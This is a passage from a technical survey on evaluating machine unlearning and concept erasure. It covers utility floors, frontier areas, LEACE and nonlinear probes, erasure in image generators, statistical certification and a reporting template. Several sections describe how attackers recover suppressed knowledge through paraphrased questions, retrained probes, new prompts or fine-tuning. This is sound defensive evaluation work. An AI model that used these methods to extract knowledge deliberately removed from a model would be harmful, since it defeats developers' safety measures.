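The minimum capability a method must retain, or *floor*, may affect which method ranks first. Wang and colleagues report that changing the floor didn't change the order of methods on the 5% task, but a later experiment in *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a different result. *GRU* introduces a technique that changes each forgetting update so that it doesn't conflict with the update that would preserve retained data. The paper adds this technique to gradient ascent and NPO, and uses the same mixing procedure to compare the results at three floors.

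Here are the results for Phi-1.5 after unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors. The scores are logarithms of TOFU's p-value, so a perfect match with the retrained reference would score 0, and the original model scores −28.8:

| Utility kept | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with GRU | NPO | NPO with GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | −22.0 | −8.6 | −15.7 | −9.5 |
| 90% | −28.1 | −15.2 | −20.1 | −12.9 |
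| 95% | −28.1 | −18.8 | −25.0 | −14.0 |

With GRU, gradient ascent is slightly ahead at the 85% floor, but NPO is ahead at 90% and 95%. The lead at 85% is small and the table doesn't include the spread between seeds, so the change in ranking may be due to chance. The benefit of GRU is much clearer. It improved both methods at all three floors, and again when the task was to forget 10% of the authors. The choice among these floors may therefore affect which method ranks first, but it doesn't affect whether adding GRU helps.

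Without any utility floor, NPO with GRU scored −0.9 on this task, which would pass as indistinguishable from the reference at the usual 5% threshold, but that model kept only 76% of the original's utility. With 85% of the utility, the score was −9.5, which fails by a wide margin, as do all the other scores in the table. Reporting only the −0.9 would therefore make the problem look nearly solved.

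An evaluator should set the floors before running the sweep, because once the results are in, it is easy to pick a floor at which a favourite method wins. It makes sense to include at least one strict floor, such as 95% or 99%, because a company is unlikely to release a model that has lost a tenth of its ability. A method with no run above a floor gets a suppression of 0 there, the same as the original model. It also helps to set a separate floor for each capability measure. None of these sources prescribes these floors.

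### The area under the frontier

A table of floors gets long with many methods and benchmarks. Shkabrii and colleagues summarise each frontier by the area under it. They rescale both scores and cap them at 1, so an area of 1 means the method reached the target without losing any capability. PINT, their own method, had an average area of 0.95 across benchmarks, and none of the six other methods had more than 0.90.

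The area has a concrete meaning. It is the capability a developer could expect to keep if the required suppression were equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A real developer usually knows roughly how much suppression is necessary, and two methods with nearly the same area can differ greatly at that level. Suppose two methods have the following frontiers:

| Suppression | Method A: retained capability | Method B: retained capability |
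|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Drawn as staircases, the areas are

A: 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.895

B: 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.900.

The methods look almost equally good, with B slightly ahead. But A keeps 5 or 6 points more capability than B at any suppression up to 0.8, and beyond that B keeps 25 points more. A company that wants its model to be less likely to quote a novel might be satisfied with a suppression of 0.8 and would do better with A, while a company that has to remove a weapons protocol would need B.

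The area also depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched each method's settings. Suppose the team behind A tries one more setting and gets a suppression of 0.9 with a capability of 0.90. A's area rises to 0.925, which puts A ahead of B, although neither method has changed. Giving all methods an equal number of runs reduces this problem.

A method can have a large area without reaching the target. If a third method has only one run, with suppression and capability both at 0.95, its area is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, larger than the area of either A or B. Falling short of full suppression reduces its area by only 0.05, but makes it useless to a developer who needs full suppression.

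Averaging over benchmarks hides more. PINT averages 0.95, but on MUSE's news questions every method, including PINT, reduced the model's utility by at least a third before reaching the target. Shkabrii and colleagues publish every frontier, so readers can check this. Their overview figure rescales the areas on each benchmark so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This makes small differences visible but also exaggerates them. If all seven methods had areas between 0.93 and 0.95, the worst would still appear at the centre of the figure and the best at its edge.

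For deletion requests, the evaluator should calculate the area with closeness to the reference on the horizontal axis, because capping suppression hides over-forgetting.

### Why one number per method isn't enough

*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) proves that no summary can avoid all these problems. It defines frontier A as better than frontier B if the two differ and every point on B is equalled or beaten on all measures by some point on A. With two or more measures, no finite set of scores, each calculated from a single frontier, is always enough to determine whether one frontier is better than another. This applies to the area, the best average score and any fixed combination of such numbers. Roughly speaking, a frontier can have any number of points, and a fixed number of scores can't record where they all are.

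A better frontier always has a larger area, so if B has the larger area, A can't be better than B. But B may be better than A, or the two may cross, and the areas can't be used to determine which. In the example above, the areas of 0.900 and 0.895 show only that B is better than A somewhere.

The proof doesn't apply to numbers calculated from two frontiers together. A simple choice is the largest lead of each method over the other. If F_A(s) and F_B(s) are the heights of the two staircases at suppression s, A's largest lead is

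max over s of [F_A(s) − F_B(s)],

and B's is the same with A and B swapped. In the example, A's largest lead is 0.06 and B's is 0.25. Since both are positive, the frontiers cross. If A's largest lead were 0 and B's were still 0.25, B would be at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. None of the unlearning papers discussed here reports these two numbers, but anyone who has drawn the frontiers can calculate them. The evaluator should also report where the frontiers cross, which in the example is at a suppression of 0.8, and repeat the comparison with several seeds, because a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

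Comparing seven methods this way takes a seven-by-seven table, in which each row lists one method's largest lead over each of the others. A method whose column contains only zeros is at least as good as all the others at every level of suppression. If no column is all zeros, no method is best at every level, and the paper should report which method is best at each level.

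## Applying the steps to concept erasure

The steps so far also work for concept erasure, but the attacker and the measures differ. Suppose a company wants to share a language model's internal representations of job applicants' biographies with recruiters, without revealing anyone's gender. The attacker has the edited representations and knows the gender of some applicants. They use these examples to train a classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the gender of the other applicants.

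Suppression is how far the probe's accuracy falls towards chance. Retained capability is how well another classifier does the permitted task, such as predicting each applicant's profession. On the attacker form, the budget covers how many labelled examples the attacker can use and which kinds of probe they can train. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use combinations of the numbers.

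### Linear guardedness and LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) identifies when linear probes fail. A representation X *linearly guards* a concept Z if, for every convex loss function, no linear probe predicts Z with a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the average representation is the same for every group, such as women and men, or equivalently when every component of X has zero covariance with Z.

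Half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss over a group is at least its loss on the group's average representation. If all groups share the same average, the probe can do no better than if it received that average as every input, so it can't beat a constant guess.

LEACE is the smallest edit that meets this condition. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

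r(x) = x − g · [gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [gᵀΣ⁻¹g],

where μ is the average representation, Σ is its covariance matrix and g lists the covariance of each component with the concept. The expression in the first pair of brackets is the best linear prediction of the concept from x, relative to its average. LEACE subtracts a multiple of this prediction from each component, in proportion to the component's covariance with the concept, which brings every covariance to zero. Among all edits of the form Px + b that do this, LEACE changes the representations least in mean square.

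Erasing a concept can have little effect on a model's other capabilities. After gender was erased from the language model BERT's representations of biographies, linear probes predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy in classifying 28 professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing other concepts can do more damage. When Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech from every layer of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from losing the concept rather than from the editing itself.

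LEACE gives no protection against nonlinear probes. Suppose a feature is always 0 for men and either −1 or 1, equally often, for women. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe fails, but squaring the feature reveals everyone's gender.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this gap on photographs of celebrities. They took representations from four vision models, used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones, and tested the result with three probes. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. These are the ranges across the four models, averaged over 85 pairs of an attribute and a permitted task:

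| Probe | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, tested on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The score of 0.5 follows from the mathematics of LEACE whatever the images contain, so it is not evidence of protection. An evaluator who reported only this score would claim complete suppression, even though a small trained network could still recover the attribute from the representations.

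### A frontier that can be calculated exactly

For real representations, nobody can calculate the best possible trade-off. It is possible in a model with two features, u and v, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The concept to erase is u, and the permitted task is to predict

y = ρu + √(1 − ρ²)·v,

where ρ is the correlation between the concept and the task. Both scores are R², the share of the variance that the best predictor explains.

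The eraser adds independent noise with variance λ² to u and leaves v alone. The best estimate of u then has

concept R² = 1/(1 + λ²).

The task keeps everything it got from v, which is 1 − ρ² of its variance, and the recoverable share of what it got from u:

task R² = 1 − ρ² + ρ²/(1 + λ²).

Substituting the concept R² gives task R² = 1 − ρ² + ρ² × concept R², which is a straight line. With suppression s = 1 − concept R², retained capability is 1 − ρ²s. If ρ² = 0.25, full erasure lowers task R² from 1 to 0.75. Every point on this line corresponds to an actual noise level, so the earlier warning about joining points with straight lines doesn't apply.

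The line is the exact frontier for any eraser that keeps v intact, as it would have to if it didn't know what the task was. An eraser that knows the task can do better by releasing only y. The task R² is then 1, although the concept R² is just 0.25. To suppress the concept further, it can release the single number √c·u + √(1 − c)·v, where c is the concept R² it is willing to allow. For c up to ρ², the best possible task R² is

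(ρ√c + √(1 − ρ²)·√(1 − c))².

With ρ² = 0.25, the two frontiers compare as follows:

| Noise λ² | Concept R² | Task R², v kept intact | Task R², eraser knows the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An eraser that knows the task loses almost no capability under partial erasure, but at full erasure it loses a quarter, the same as the eraser that doesn't know the task. Most of that loss comes at the very end, when reducing the concept R² from 0.10 to 0 (full erasure) lowers task performance by 21 points. A plot that stops slightly short of full erasure could therefore make the method look much less damaging than it is. The release that is best for one task may also be useless for another, so the evaluator should say whether the eraser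 used task labels.

### Fixed and retrained probes

Suppose the eraser merely shrinks u to a tenth of its size. A probe trained on the original data reads the shrunken value as its estimate of u, and its R² falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. An attacker who retrains the probe multiplies the value by ten and recovers u perfectly. Here are the scores for both kinds of probe, again with ρ² = 0.25:

| Edit | Fixed: concept R² / task R² | Retrained: concept R² / task R² |
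|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Shrink u to a tenth | 0.19 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Add noise with λ² = 1 | 0.00 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.88 |

With fixed probes, shrinking u gives points on exactly the same line as the real frontier, so the plot would look like a typical trade-off even though shrinking u removes nothing.

An evaluator can't trace a trade-off curve for LEACE by applying only part of the edit, because every partial version is invertible and a retrained probe can undo it. In the two-feature model, for example, the full edit deletes u, while half of the edit would only halve it. LEACE therefore gives a single point for each concept, and tracing a curve requires adding noise or using another method.

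Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, show the difference on a real model. They edited the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B so that states produced by toxic prompts would resemble those produced by harmless ones. A fixed probe, trained on the original states, judged whether the edit had worked, and fresh probes tried to work out which edited states came from toxic prompts. For the last column, the attacker knew the method and reversed it where possible before training:

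| Edit | Toxic states that the fixed probe calls harmless | Accuracy of fresh probes | Accuracy after reversing the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% | – |
| Activation addition (adds a fixed direction) | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC (matches the averages and covariances of the two groups) | 93.7% | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Simai and colleagues' method | 92.9% | 77.1% | 77.1% |

Activation addition did best of the three methods against the fixed probe. But fresh probes identified the source of every edited state, which they couldn't do before the edit, so the edit apparently left its own mark. MiMiC did best against fresh probes until the attacker reversed it. Simai and colleagues' method compresses the state into fewer numbers and has no exact inverse. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but the topic of the prompt alone predicts toxicity 71.4% of the time, so no method could reduce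 probe accuracy much below 71.4% without also removing the topic.

A fixed probe is the right test if the goal is to change the behaviour of a deployed system that nobody will retrain, such as a hiring classifier. If the goal is to stop an attacker from recovering the concept, evaluators have to retrain the probe on the edited representations.

Evaluators must also choose whether to retrain the classifier for the permitted task. In Belrose and colleagues' experiment with biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between how often the profession classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier after LEACE raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but also widened the gap to 0.158. Evaluators should therefore report whether they retrained each classifier, and on how many examples.

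### The cost of stopping nonlinear probes

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measures this trade-off as a curve. Its method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which detects both linear and nonlinear dependence. With a suitable similarity function, HSIC is zero only if the representation and the concept are statistically independent, in which case no probe can predict the concept better than guessing.

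In each round, Obliviator trains a small network to produce output that depends as little as possible on the concept and as much as possible on the original representation. It then rearranges the output so that the next round can preserve useful information more easily. A supervised version also uses the task labels. Akbari and colleagues measured both accuracies after every round, so the number of rounds is the strength setting.

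They scored each point by the most accurate of ten probes: three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs, another type of classifier). This precaution was useful when they tried erasing gender in a single step, because the neural networks did no better than guessing while an SVM was about 80% accurate. After they compressed the representations, the networks did about as well as the SVM, so the gender information had been there before and the networks had only been hard to train.

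Under these probes, the best of the earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing, depending on the data set, while Obliviator continued to guessing level or close to it. Most of the results come as plotted curves, but one experiment gives the points in numbers. The task is to predict the sentiment of tweets, and the concept is race, inferred from dialect. Akbari and colleagues varied the overlap between the two. In the 80% column, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets are in African-American English:

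| Race accuracy | Sentiment accuracy, 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasing race almost completely lowers accuracy by less than one point when there is no overlap, but by nearly 15 points when the overlap is strongest, which leaves accuracy not far above 50%. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly race and the representation depend on each other. The overlap itself may also contribute, because in the two-feature model the capability lost through full erasure is ρ², which grows with the overlap.

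Part of the cost measured for Obliviator came from the method. Simai and colleagues train an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the representation and a decoder rebuilds the original. The decoder also receives the concept as an input, so the compressed version doesn't need to contain it. A penalty on HSIC, multiplied by a weight λ, pushes the concept out. Their results at roughly equal suppression on the biographies were:

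| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the most common answer would give an accuracy of 53.7% for gender and about 30% for profession. The higher Obliviator figures are generally for the supervised version, which the autoencoder beat without using profession labels. Profession accuracy with unedited BERT representations is 80.5%, so the autoencoder kept about 87% of the capability after correction for chance, and Obliviator kept 51% to 61%.

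The autoencoder's results are also reported as curves, but with few points, with four values of λ for BERT, three or four for the other models, and two for the tweets. For every method, Simai and colleagues trained five seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off. This treats the methods equally, but it probably makes the curves too high. Akbari and colleagues instead published their lowest curve. A lucky seed probably doesn't explain a lead of 13 points, but it could explain some of the smaller leads.

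Simai and colleagues also tested directly for remaining dependence between race and the edited tweets. The test never detected any with samples of 1,000 tweets. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one data set and 10 of 20 on the other, while chance alone would produce about one detection in 20. Some information about race therefore survived, and an attacker with enough labelled examples might be able to use it.

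Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Simai and colleagues prove that a compressed version independent of the concept keeps as much information as any such version could, provided the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly. They assume that everything else in the representation is independent of the concept, and they don't show that training reaches this ideal. Evaluators therefore still have to rely on probes, and a new kind of probe may find information about the concept that earlier ones missed.

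### When the task gives the concept away

Sometimes the permitted task reveals the concept. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a score of 0.886.

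He and colleagues compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the average representations separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung:

| Score | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
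| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker who knows the diagnosis can still pick out patients with a tube, with a score of 0.771. Corrected for chance, suppression on this measure is only (0.870 − 0.771)/(0.870 − 0.5) = 0.27. An evaluator who looked only at the score for all patients might conclude that the representations reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis, because that score is below 0.886. The score for all patients also makes TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE at hiding the tube, although the two methods do about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE is also much better for anyone who uses a linear classifier.

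The two aims conflict in principle. He and colleagues prove that if the concept and the task are correlated, no edit can linearly guard the concept both overall and within each diagnosis unless it also removes the linear signal for the task. An evaluator therefore has to choose between the two aims before measuring. If recipients are allowed to know the diagnosis, the relevant measure is how much the representations reveal about the concept beyond what the diagnosis already reveals. Comparison with a retrained reference model similarly separates what a model learned from what it could have guessed.

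These results give only one point for each eraser, and only 34 X-rays in each test set had a tube but no collapsed lung. Across the celebrity photographs, however, He and colleagues could predict most of the performance loss LEACE caused in linear classifiers from statistics calculated before erasure. Someone deciding whether to erase a concept can therefore estimate this loss in advance.

### Image generators

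Some methods for image generators also edit internal representations. *Steering* shifts a generator's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a concept away is a special case of LEACE when the activations are standardised. In that case, the guarantee covers only linear dependence. Other methods retrain part of the generator.

In either case, the evaluator usually generates many pictures from prompts that name the concept and uses an image classifier to count how many still show it. To assess retained capability, the evaluator measures how often the model still produces what other prompts describe, as well as picture quality.

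Both scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark for three problems that existing metrics miss: damage to neighbouring concepts, evasion of the erasure, and attribute leakage. In one example, a generator that had unlearned "car" still produced a red car when prompted for one, and erasing "red car" damaged pictures of red buses. Erasing the narrower concepts one at a time removed the target more effectively than erasing them all at once.

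Erased concepts can also reappear when related prompts use different wording, because many methods are tied to the prompts used during erasure (*Beyond Text Prompts*, 2026). Adding reference images to the erasure procedure covers more of the concept, but it may also suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. The paper also criticises most benchmarks for testing erasure strength much more thoroughly than whether similar concepts, the image generator's adjacent knowledge, survive.

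The evaluator should therefore score each type of prompt separately. Here is an invented example for a generator that should no longer draw cars:

| Prompts | Correct before erasure | After erasure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a car | 98% | 3% | Suppression 0.97 |
| Name a type of car | 97% | 60% | Suppression 0.38 |
| Describe a car without naming it | 90% | 45% | Suppression 0.50 |
| Name a bus or a lorry | 95% | 70% | Retained capability 0.74 |

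The suppression scores assume a target detection rate of zero. If the classifier detects cars in 2% of pictures that contain none, the target should be 2%. Against an attacker who can try different prompts, suppression is at most 0.38, and averaging the three scores would hide this.

The image classifier can stay fixed in this test because it is used to detect what a person would see in the picture. An attacker can change the prompt or, with access to the weights, the generator itself. The equivalent of retraining a probe is therefore to search for new prompts or briefly train the generator further, and evaluators should report whether they tried either.

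Evaluations of image generators often compare pictures before and after erasure at one setting, which gives a single point. Some methods have a setting that would make a curve easy to draw. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) limits how much each training step may increase the error on retained data. With a limit of zero, training stops if forgetting and retaining pull in exactly opposite directions. A higher limit allows more forgetting but also more damage. Running the method at several limits and scoring every generator on all four types of prompt would give three suppression curves, each plotted against the survival of buses and lorries.

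## Choosing a setting, writing the report and judging one

A frontier shows what a method can do at every level of suppression, but a developer can release only one model. To choose it, they need a limit on one of the two axes. They can set the lowest suppression they will accept and take the setting that keeps the most capability, or set the lowest capability they will accept and take the setting that suppresses the most. If sᵢ is the suppression of run i after the most successful attack and rᵢ is its retained capability, the two rules are

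maximise rᵢ among the runs with sᵢ ≥ s_min

and

maximise sᵢ among the runs with rᵢ ≥ r_min.

Here is an invented frontier for one method:

| Setting | Suppression, plain questions | Suppression, worst attack | General capability | Adjacent capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
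| E | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

If the developer requires a suppression of 0.80 against the worst attack, C, D and E qualify, and C keeps the most capability of the three. If the developer instead requires 95% of general capability and 90% of adjacent capability, only A and B qualify, and B suppresses more. An evaluator who tested only plain questions would also pick B under the first rule, because B scores exactly 0.80 on those questions.

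Fixing the suppression makes sense when a leak would do serious harm, as with a weapons protocol. A company that only wants its model to quote a novel less often can fix the capability. A deletion request needs both a lower and an upper limit on suppression, such as 0.9 and 1.1, because forgetting too much is also an error. Whether suppression or capability is fixed, the neighbouring settings are worth checking. For example, a floor of 70% on general capability alone would select E, which has 21 points less general capability than D and only 0.02 more suppression.

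Sometimes no setting qualifies. In the example, no setting reaches a suppression of 0.80 under attack while retaining 90% of adjacent capability. The developer can then try another method, keep the weights behind an interface so that the attacker has fewer options, or not release the model. Similarly, in the housing survey, an agency that tolerated matches for only 10% of the targets would have found no noise level that met its limit, because the share of targets matched stayed at about 11%.

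### Who sets the limit, and when

The US standards agency NIST (2023) tells federal agencies that they cannot eliminate the risk of inference from data that still contain any information, only reduce it to an acceptable level. NIST suggests that agencies create a review board to decide what is acceptable, adopt a standard with measurable performance levels and test the risk with re-identification studies.

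Medicines regulators have gone further and included the risk limit on a form. Companies seeking approval for a medicine in the European Union or Canada must anonymise the clinical documents that the regulators publish. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the anonymisation of clinical reports for the purpose of publication* recommends that companies identify possible attackers and plausible attacks, consider data utility and set a risk threshold before they choose an anonymisation method. Under the agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), companies enter the risk before anonymisation, the target risk and the risk that remains. Regulators encourage a target of 0.09, or about a 1 in 11 chance of re-identification. The form is now mandatory, according to the agency's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'*.

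The company still chooses the reference population, which can be the patients in one trial, in all similar trials or in a whole region. A larger population generally makes the same record look safer, so a threshold constrains the company only if the method for measuring the risk is also fixed in advance.

None of these sources covers unlearning, but the same division of work seems sensible. Whoever is accountable for the harm should set the limit, which usually means the developer's safety or legal staff and, where one exists, a regulator. The researcher who designed the method should not set it, because they have a stake in the result. A researcher with no particular deployment in mind can publish the frontier and show which setting follows from each of two or three plausible limits.

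A team should set the limit before seeing the results, because almost any setting looks reasonable against a limit chosen to fit it. A team that prefers setting B could call a suppression of 0.60 sufficient, and a team that prefers D could insist on 0.90. Recording the limit in a dated note before the sweep prevents this. If the limit later turns out to be a mistake, the team can change it openly, much as the medicines form has a section where companies justify deviations from the guidance.

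### Choosing with a statistical guarantee

A setting that meets the limit in a test may still break it in use. If 20 settings have true scores near the limit, some will pass by luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to control the chance of such a mistake. The user chooses a limit α on the error rate and a tolerated probability δ of certifying a setting that exceeds it. For each setting, the method calculates how likely a result at least as good as the observed one would be if the true rate exceeded α. It certifies the setting only if this probability is small enough.

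Suppose a model may answer at most 10% of forget questions, δ (the permitted probability of error) is also 10%, and the evaluator has 400 questions. If they test one setting, it passes with up to 31 correct answers (7.75%), by an exact binomial calculation. If they test 20 settings, the simplest correction is to test each at δ/20, which lowers the cutoff to 24 correct answers (6%). The probability is then at least 90% that every setting that passes has a true rate within the limit, so the developer can choose whichever passing setting keeps the most capability.

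Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, make this less strict by splitting the data. They use one part to find the frontier and order its settings from most to least likely to pass, then test the settings in that order on the other part, stopping at the first failure. Because the order doesn't depend on the test data, each setting can use the full δ. With 200 questions left for testing, a setting in the example passes with up to 14 correct answers (7%). A capability floor can serve as a second limit, in which case a setting must pass both tests. If none passes, the procedure returns no setting. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used it to speed up text classifiers, but it fits an unlearning sweep well because the evaluator should already be choosing runs on one half of the questions and scoring them on the other.

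Two groups have proposed something similar for unlearning itself. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that developers should certify what a model produces and stop aiming for closeness to a retrained reference. A grader marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the unlearned model must satisfy

P(acceptable answer, retain distribution) ≥ 1 − α

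P(unacceptable answer, forget distribution) ≥ β.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.90, for instance, a model would have to answer at least 95% of retain questions correctly and fail at least 90% of forget questions. Alkhatib and colleagues point to *Learn then Test* as a way to certify this from a finite sample, but they don't certify an unlearned model themselves.

Alkhatib and colleagues' case against the retrained reference rests partly on examples. An image generator trained only on Creative Commons photographs still drew a recognisable SpongeBob. When they retrained an image classifier without the forget set, its accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 84% to 33%. Each classifier, original and retrained, also gave a set of likely labels, built to include the right one about 95% of the time. On the forgotten images, the set missed the right label at a rate of 0.06 before retraining and 0.08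 after. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) calls this mismatch "fake conformal unlearning". These examples are persuasive if the aim is to keep something from users, but they matter less for a deletion request. Alkhatib and colleagues concede that privacy law mainly concerns how developers process data.

The definition also has a practical problem, because it uses the same grader for both sets. This works if the grader checks whether answers are correct. But if it checks whether answers are harmless, the second condition requires the model to give harmful answers to forget questions. An evaluator who wants to limit harm needs a separate grader for each set.

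In *FROC*, Goh, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine insufficient forgetting and lost utility into one risk score. Their system calculates the score for many settings and builds a table of the settings admissible at each level of tolerated risk. They tested three versions of gradient ascent on three language models. The version that added ordinary training on retained data had the lowest risk on two models, but on the third only the version with a penalty for drifting from the original model did well, so a developer can't reuse a table made for another model.

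Goh and colleagues say that their inequality expresses a risk budget, not a formal guarantee, and they leave provable guarantees to future work. The calculation would need changes to provide one, because it uses the same kind of bound as *Learn then Test*, which requires losses between 0 and 1, while FROC's combined score has no upper limit. As with any composite score, strong forgetting can also offset lost capability.

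Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, have a second model judge each response and send it back for revision until a version passes or the attempts run out. They use sample prompts to set the maximum number of attempts so that at least a share 1 − α of responses pass. If the judge makes errors at a rate ε, the guarantee falls to 1 − α − ε, so a 3% error rate reduces a nominal 95% to 92%. The weights still contain the knowledge being suppressed, so an attacker who has them can get at it by running the model without the judge.

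### Why an attacker can get around the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, but an attacker looks for questions that recover the suppressed information. For instance, gradient difference seemed to have removed all the tested facts about famous people until the evaluator paraphrased the questions. A certificate based on the original wording could have been mathematically correct and still have given the developer no information about the risk from such an attacker.

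The evaluator can improve on this by counting an item as leaked if any attack in a fixed set recovers it. The guarantee then covers those attacks on new items from the same source, but not an attack that someone designs after studying the model. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail under adversarial probing, and suggest methods that allow for a shift between test data and real use. Those methods need some knowledge of the shift or a limit on its size, and nobody can supply either for an attacker who keeps trying new attacks.

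The guarantees also apply to averages, so Method B in the phone-number example would easily meet a limit of 10% even though it left one person with no protection. A statistical guarantee helps protect against choosing a setting that only looked good by luck, and a report that includes one should name the questions, the attacks and the limit it covers.

### A proposed report

The following report combines the recommendations made so far with the medicines form's items on limits and deviations. No source prescribes this report for unlearning.

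| Item | What to include | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and limits | Whether the aim is deletion or keeping knowledge from users; the lowest acceptable suppression and capability; who set them and when | A suppression of 1.5 is an error for deletion but may be a success for hazardous knowledge. The date shows that the limits came before the results. |
| Attacker forms | Access, prior knowledge and budget for each attacker, and the attacks run | Readers can dispute an entry or suggest a stronger attacker. |
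| Measures and anchors | Each test, its scoring and number of questions; raw scores for the original model and the target | Readers can redo the rescaling and see whether the gap between the anchors is wide enough to be informative. |
| Settings and budget | Ranges searched, number of runs and processor-hours for each method, including preliminary runs | A method with more tuning has more chances of a lucky result. |
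| All runs | A data file with one row per run, including failures | A reader with a different limit can choose a different setting. |
| Frontiers | One staircase for each attacker and capability measure, with the band across seeds | Curves can cross, and a lead narrower than the band may be due to chance. |
| Uneven effects | Adjacent capability, the lowest-scoring subjects and the worst-protected items | An average can hide a complete failure. |
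| Chosen setting | The setting, the rule that selected it and its scores on new questions | A different rule may select a different winner, and the score that won is probably too high. |
| Deviations | Every change to the original plan, with a reason | Readers can judge whether a change favoured one method. |

The data file is the most useful to readers and takes the least work to produce. Each row needs the method, all its settings, the random seed, the number of training steps, and the raw score on every test before and after every attack. The file should also mark which runs the authors used to choose the setting. If the forget set is hazardous, the file can include the scores and omit the text of the answers.

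It also helps to run each attack on a model known to retain the knowledge but suppress it, such as one trained only to refuse. If the attack recovers nothing from this model, the attack probably doesn't work, and its failure against the new method is only weak evidence that the method removed the knowledge. This check complements the control model that never had the knowledge, which is used to measure how much the attack teaches.

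### A reduced version for small budgets

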